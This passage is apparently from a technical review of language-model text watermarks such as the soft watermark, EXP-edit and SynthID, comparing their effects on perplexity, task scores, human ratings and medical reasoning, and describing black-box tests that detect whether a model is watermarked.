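Perplexity has given conflicting results for this watermark. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust Semantics-based Watermark for Large Language Models against Paraphrasing*, tested EXP-edit on OPT-6.7B with texts of about 200 tokens and found that it raised perplexity by around 10, compared with about 1 for two versions of the soft watermark. They suggest that EXP-edit probably adjusts the scores of the whole vocabulary, but the scheme doesn't change the scores. Since its average effect on log-perplexity should be zero at this length, a mismatch in sampling settings is again a plausible cause. Whatever the cause, perplexity did differ for the scheme that the judge scored lower, so this is a poor example of a quality loss that perplexity would fail to detect.

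Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*, found no such rise. Their benchmark, UWbench, evaluates "unbiased" (distortion-free) watermarks. For each task, they generated one output for each of 1,000 prompts. They measured the perplexity of summaries and the BLEU score of translations. BLEU measures how much a translation's word sequences overlap with those of a reference translation, and higher is better.

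| Watermark | Perplexity (summaries) | BLEU (translations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.39 | 20.17 |
| Soft, δ = 1 | 6.85 | 19.92 |
| Soft, δ = 2 | 8.37 | 17.94 |
| EXP-edit | 6.19 | 20.49 |
| ITS-edit | 6.58 | 17.99 |

EXP-edit did as well as unwatermarked text on both measures, which is evidence against the idea that the method itself damages text. Low perplexity alone wouldn't be enough to show this. Cai and colleagues prove that a distorted model can have lower perplexity than the original, for instance by always producing the sequence to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability.

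ITS-edit, the other scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues, uses one random number per step to choose from a shuffled list of tokens. It has the same distortion-free guarantee, yet it lost about as much BLEU as the soft watermark at δ = 2. An unlucky key or a fault in the implementation could be responsible, but the cause can't be determined from these scores. Even when a scheme is proven distortion-free, the system that a provider runs still needs to be tested.

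### Detecting a watermark by repeated questions

Singh and Zou's classifiers need labelled examples from the same model with and without its watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues developed tests that require only sending prompts and reading the answers. Each test checks for a side effect of one family of watermarks.

The test for the soft watermark and its relatives has the model complete a sentence such as "I bought" with a random choice from four fruits, and places a repeated digit just before the answer. An ordinary model may prefer some fruits, but its preference shouldn't depend much on the digit. A watermark hashes the tokens just before the answer, so changing the digit can turn a fruit from red to green. The test uses ten sentence openings and nine digits, with 100 answers for each combination, and checks whether preferences shift with the digit across all the openings.

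The test for fixed-key schemes such as EXP counts distinct answers. A key of *n* steps has only *n* starting points, each of which always gives the same answer to the same prompt. After *q* requests, the expected number of distinct answers is *n*(1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*q*). Gloaguen and colleagues requested 1,000 continuations of "This is the story of", each 50 tokens long. An ordinary model should produce about 1,000 distinct continuations. The formula gives 251 for a key of 256 steps, the length that Singh and Zou used, and 791 for a key of 2,048 steps. On Mistral 7B, the median p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong without a watermark, was about 4 in 10^105 for the short key and 2 in a million for the long one.

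A third family of watermarking schemes switches the watermark off when the preceding tokens have occurred before, to avoid reusing the same randomness. The test prompts the model to choose between two fruits and compares its choices with the watermark on and off.

In the main experiments, the median p-value fell below 0.05 only when the model had a watermark from the family that the test targets. Gloaguen and colleagues estimate the average cost at less than $3 for the first test, $0.30 for the second and $0.10 for the third. They found no evidence of a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, but the tests might miss a scheme based on a new idea.

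If a model can write only 256 different stories, someone who asks for 1,000, to compare ideas or to build a dataset, loses most of the variety. Someone who reads only one story loses nothing, so a judge that compares one pair of texts per prompt can't detect the loss.

A better scheme could reduce watermarking's effect on the text but couldn't remove it. Wu and colleagues prove that no detectable watermark can preserve the model's distribution when someone repeats a prompt under a fixed key. If every key produced exactly the original distribution, the text would carry no information about which key the provider had used, so a detector couldn't identify the watermark.

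UWbench includes a measure of this drift. It sends each prompt many times to the watermarked and the unwatermarked model, scores the answers, for example by perplexity, and averages each model's scores for each prompt. It then averages the absolute differences between the two models across prompts. If the watermark raises the score by 0.5 on one prompt and lowers it by 0.5 on another, an ordinary average shows no change, while this measure gives 0.5. Sampling noise would produce some difference even between identical models, so Wu and colleagues subtract the difference measured between the unwatermarked model and an independent copy of itself. With 10,000 answers and scores between −1 and 1, their bound implies that noise moves the final figure by 0.1 or more in at most about one in 2,000 trials. Because the measure uses absolute differences, a high value shows that the watermark has changed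 the answers to particular prompts, but not whether it made them better or worse.

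## Task scores, human ratings and deployed systems

Researchers can also measure how much a watermark reduces the quality of a model's output by giving the model tasks with known answers or asking people to rate its text. The results range from no detectable loss to near-total collapse. Much of this variation comes from differences in the strength of the watermark, which depends on how short a text the detector has to recognise.

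### Equal detection rates over nine tasks

Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *WaterBench*, compared four watermarks on two chat models, Llama-2-7B-chat and InternLM-7B-8k. They tested the soft watermark, the hard version that bans red tokens, a version with one fixed green list for every position, and "V2", a later variant of the soft watermark that computes the z-score differently. For a fair comparison, they tuned each watermark until the detector caught about 95% of marked texts, averaged over nine tasks that included factual questions, long explanations, code completion and summaries. Most scores measured overlap with a reference answer. For open-ended instructions, GPT-4 compared each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

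| Watermark on Llama-2-7B-chat | γ | δ | Overall score | Win rate on instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 28.3 | 54.7% |
| Hard | 0.25 | ban | 10.1 | 1.1% |
| Soft | 0.1 | 10 | 10.7 | 0.6% |
| Fixed list | 0.1 | 10 | 9.1 | 0.2% |
| V2 | 0.25 | 15 | 11.2 | 0.9% |

The overall score fell by 60% to 68%. These settings are far stronger than the δ of 4 at which Singh and Zou's judge preferred unwatermarked text. A δ of 10 multiplies the weight of every green token by about 22,000. Even a red token with a probability of 0.999 would fall to about 0.31 if green tokens held a tenth of the remaining probability. With γ at 0.1, the model's most likely token is red nine times in ten. Some of the output was broken. Asked how fast mining adds to the world's gold, the model with the soft watermark wrote a sentence and a half and then repeated "In recent history" until it reached the length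 limit.

The settings had to be so strong because the answers were short. A text of *T* tokens has its highest possible z-score, √(*T*(1 − γ)/γ), when every token is green. To reach a threshold of 4, it needs at least 16 tokens at γ = 0.5, six at γ = 0.25 and two at γ = 0.1. The reference answers to the factual questions average less than three words. A detector can identify watermarked answers this short only if the green list is tiny and the model almost always chooses from it. Longer answers would have been detectable with a much milder watermark, but Tu and colleagues used the same setting for every task.

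Singh and Zou repeated the test on Llama-2 with a target of 70%. For the soft watermark they chose γ = 0.75 and δ = 15. With these settings, the detector caught none of the factual answers, which would have needed about 50 tokens to be detected. It still caught every long-form answer, and the score on those fell by only 8.7%. The win rate on open-ended instructions fell much further, from 54.7% to 19.0%. This setting still nearly bans a quarter of the vocabulary, so the best next word is unavailable about one time in four. The long-form score, ROUGE-L, counts words that an answer shares with the reference in the same order. Unwatermarked answers scored only 21 out of 100 on it, and it may barely reflect clumsy phrasing that would make an answer lose a direct comparison.

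Human raters agreed with GPT-4 about these texts. Three raters each compared 100 answers from each of five versions of the model, one unwatermarked and four watermarked, with answers from text-davinci-003, for 1,500 votes in total. Tu and colleagues measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4's kappa with the three raters was 0.83, 0.64 and 0.65, while the raters' kappa with one another ranged from 0.59 to 0.62. The win rates from the raters' votes were also close to GPT-4's. This is good evidence that readers notice a near-ban on part of the vocabulary. The raters didn't see texts from the 95% setting, where the damage is obvious, or from a mild setting such as δ = 2, where their opinion would have been more useful.

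Tu and colleagues also tested two versions of a distortion-free watermark on Llama-2. The overall score changed by −1.3% and +2.8%. The detector caught at least 99% of long-form answers but almost none of the factual ones. The win rate on instructions rose from 54.7% to about 63%. A watermark that preserves the model's distribution shouldn't improve its answers, and the gap is too large to be sampling noise over 805 instructions. Something else probably differed between the runs, so a gap of several points in this win rate is weak evidence about a watermark, though a fall to 1% is much stronger evidence.

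### Moderate settings

*Downstream Trade-offs of a Family of Text Watermarks* (Ajith, Singh and Pruthi, 2024) criticises *WaterBench* for choosing its settings arbitrarily, since many combinations of γ and δ reach the same detection rate. An appendix to *WaterBench* supports this criticism. There, the soft watermark with γ = 0.25 and δ = 15 beats the chosen setting on both detection (96.7% against 94.9%) and overall score (11.0 against 10.7). But the difference is tiny, so a better choice wouldn't have raised the scores much while the detection target included answers of two or three words.

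Ajith and colleagues set a different target, requiring their "moderate" watermark to be detectable in 75% of freely written 50-token texts, with false alarms on 1% of unmarked ones. Among the combinations of settings that met the target, they chose the one that raised perplexity least, which gave values of δ from 0.86 to 2.13. They tested the soft watermark, a variant called EWD that changes only the detector, and SIR, which derives its green list from the meaning of the preceding text. The models were OPT, LLaMA 7B and Mistral 7B.

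They report each result relative to guessing:

normalised score = (watermarked − chance) / (unwatermarked − chance)

If guessing scores 50%, the ordinary model 80% and the watermarked model 77%, the normalised score is 0.9, a loss of 10%. By this measure, typical losses were 10–20% on classification, about 7% on multiple choice, 10–15% on short answers and 5–15% on translation. SIR did worst, with an average normalised score of 0.79 on LLaMA 7B, against 0.92 for the soft watermark. Some individual scores are noisy. On one reading-comprehension task, the soft watermark appeared to improve Mistral by 29%.

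The loss on classification tasks varies widely around the average. Every prompt in such a task ends with the same words, such as "Answer:", so the soft watermark uses the same green list whenever the model chooses a label. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the watermark on OPT had γ = 0.25, so "Yes" and "No" have the same colour under about 62% of keys, and the watermark doesn't affect the choice between them. Under the other keys, it favours one answer on every question. For 19% of keys, this reduced OPT to the level of guessing. The average loss was 14%, but a user would typically see either no loss or a severe one, depending on the key and the last words of the prompt.

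Multiple-choice questions were affected less because their options were longer, 17 to 34 words on average. Each option contains roughly the same share of green tokens, so the boosts nearly cancel when the model compares them. Short answers were also fairly robust, because the model always wrote its highest-scoring token. At δ = 2, a green token can replace a red token that was the model's top choice only if the green one was at least 14% as likely before the boost, and factual answers often have no such token.

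A mild watermark can alter the meaning of a translation. Without a watermark, Mistral correctly translated "This really is a must for our nation" into French. With SIR at the moderate setting, it wrote a fluent French sentence meaning "This is something we really miss." Mistral also makes such errors without a watermark. In another example, it changed a release date from 2021 to 2011.

Ajith and colleagues also tested a "heavy" setting, with 95% detection at 50 tokens. There, the soft watermark lowered scores by at most 24% on any task and model, compared with 62% overall in *WaterBench* at a nominally equal detection rate. The two studies used different tasks and models. They also applied the 95% requirement to different text, since Ajith and colleagues required detection in 50 tokens of free text, while *WaterBench* required it even in answers of a few words.

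### Ratings from users and hired readers

The largest study with human ratings is of SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it chooses each token by a knockout tournament. The method draws candidate tokens from the model's distribution and pairs them off. A keyed random function gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. The higher number wins each match, and ties are settled at random. The winners go on to the next round, which uses a new function, until one token is left. The detector checks whether a text's tokens have more 1s than chance would produce.

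With two candidates per match, a round leaves the average probabilities unchanged. Suppose again that "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4. If both have the same number, "grey" wins 60% of the time. If only "grey" has a 1, it wins unless both candidates are "overcast", which gives 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If only "overcast" has a 1, "grey" wins only when both candidates are "grey", which gives 0.6² = 0.36. The last two cases are equally likely and average 0.60. With three candidates per match they would average 0.576, so the watermark would change the distribution. Larger matches make the watermark easier to detect but somewhat reduce quality. Google chose two candidates per match, and it switches the watermark off wherever the last four tokens have already occurred in the same response.

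For the live test, Google sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, about 20 million responses in total. The rate at which users gave a thumbs-up was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The test was less sensitive than 20 million responses might suggest, because the rates are based only on responses that users rated, and most chatbot users rate nothing. Dathathri and colleagues don't give the number of ratings in the main paper. If one response in a hundred drew a rating and 80% of ratings were positive, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.35 percentage points. That would rule out any broad decline in everyday answers, but it wouldn't reveal a serious error in one response out of a thousand, which could move the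 rate by at most 0.1 points. Users also see only one version of an answer, so they can't tell that another would have been slightly better, and they may give a thumbs-up to a false statement they can't check.

In a second experiment, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side. The answers came from Gemma 7B-IT, a small open Google model, and responded to 3,000 questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. Dathathri and colleagues found no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. With 3,000 independent comparisons, the margin of error is around 2 percentage points, so a two-in-three preference like that of Singh and Zou's judge would have been easy to detect.

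This result doesn't contradict Singh and Zou's finding about the soft watermark at δ = 4, which is a different scheme at a strong setting. It does make their result for the distortion-free watermark look more like an effect of how they generated the texts. However, Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the version they tested somewhat reduces the variety of answers to the same prompt.

A small online quiz had a similar result. In *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*, Goedecke asked visitors which of three answers to a question carried a SynthID watermark. The thirty answers came from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. The first 278 participants produced puzzling scores, so Goedecke shuffled the questions, and the next 73 people did no better than guessing. Goedecke doesn't call the quiz a scientific study. It tests whether people can recognise a watermark, not whether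 they would prefer the text without one, and ten watermarked answers are too few to show much about rare faults.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Rare faults matter more where a single word can change a diagnosis. Developers who build specialist tools on Google's models may also receive watermarked text, because the watermark covers text generated through the API, according to a correction posted in the Google developer forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*

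Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, tested five watermarks on medical questions, using 11 language models and 7 models that also read images. The two benchmarks each have 2,000 questions. MedQA's come from US medical licensing exams, and the other benchmark's include scans or other images. The models explained their reasoning before choosing an answer. For each model and watermark, Rieff and colleagues looked for the weakest setting that gave 99% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate, which they say regulatory use requires. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, then searched the explanations for errors.

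Accuracy mostly stayed within the margin of error, but the explanations often got worse. For Phi-4-14B, a Microsoft model, a strong version of SynthID lowered accuracy on MedQA by 3.2 percentage points and raised the share of responses with the right answer but at least one flagged fault from 11.4% to 26.3%. The faults in watermarked texts included a non-existent antibiotic, "plutonium channels" in place of potassium channels, and a claim about how benzodiazepines work that is true of barbiturates. On the image questions, Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, produced 39 more made-up terms per 100 questions with the watermark than without it.

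For some models, stable accuracy on the image benchmark is weak evidence that watermarking is harmless. Lingshu-7B answered about 24% of the questions correctly without a watermark, and guessing among five options would get 20%, so its score had almost no room to fall. Near-chance accuracy also weakens another of the study's results. In up to 40% of the cases where the watermarked and unwatermarked versions both chose the right answer, their explanations contradicted each other on the diagnosis, but two unwatermarked explanations from a model that is mostly guessing would often conflict as well.

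A physician checked the judge on 650 items without knowing which model or watermark had produced them. Agreement was good on invented terms (kappa 0.75) but only moderate on misused terms (0.42), so the large increases in invented terms are the most reliable part of the result.

These figures don't describe the watermark that Google tested on Gemini users. To reach 99% detection, Rieff and colleagues had to use SynthID with more than two candidates per match, which changes the model's distribution. They also measured accuracy with two:

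| Model (MedQA) | Accuracy without watermark | SynthID, two candidates: detection | Accuracy | Stronger SynthID: detection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.2% | 91.1% | 69.5% | 100.0% | 68.8% |
| Phi-4-14B | 81.5% | 48.4% | 81.2% | 99.1% | 79.3% |
| UltraMedical-70B | 86.6% | 67.4% | 87.0% | 99.2% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.0% | 38.3% | 89.8% | 93.4% | 90.3% |

With two candidates, accuracy hardly changed, but the detector missed more than half of the texts from two of the four models. Llama-3.1-70B's output presumably has little entropy for the watermark to use. Even the strongest setting shown didn't reach 99% detection for that model, though its accuracy held up. UltraMedical-70B, a medical model of the same size, lost more than 23 points of accuracy, so size alone doesn't prevent a large loss.

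The harm also grew differently with each watermark. On Phi-4, about 12% of unwatermarked responses contained a confident error. With the soft watermark, the rate rose steadily as detection improved, reaching 21.6%. With SynthID, it stayed near 14% up to a detection rate of 84%, then jumped to 19% at 97% detection and 25% at 99%.

Perplexity rose with the strength of every watermark but predicted this damage poorly. Gemma-3-12B's perplexity rose clearly under the soft watermark with no loss of accuracy, while UltraMedical-70B lost 31 points of accuracy under another scheme with only a moderate rise in perplexity. Singh and Zou's preprint lacked this kind of evidence.

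A watermark can also affect whether a model answers at all, because safety training adjusts the same token probabilities that a watermark disturbs. In an example from *WaterBench*, the unwatermarked Llama-2 declined to give the nationality of a man called Tadashi Kato, while a watermarked version placed him in Hawaii; the reference answer was Japan. Depending on the model, watermarking can weaken refusals of harmful requests or make the model refuse harmless ones, and these shifts can persist after controlling for perplexity. Generating two to four watermarked answers and keeping the one that a separate reward model rates highest largely reverses the shifts, but requires more computation.

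For models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, watermarking only the final answer can limit the loss of quality. Rieff and colleagues tested the soft watermark on four such models, applying it either to the whole output or only to the final answer. At δ = 5, watermarking the whole output made it 36% to 69% longer, as the models kept returning to points they had already settled. The accuracy of Qwen-3.5-27B fell from 94.6% to 77.1%. When only the final answer was watermarked, its accuracy was 94.1%, and the detector still caught 98.8% of the answers.
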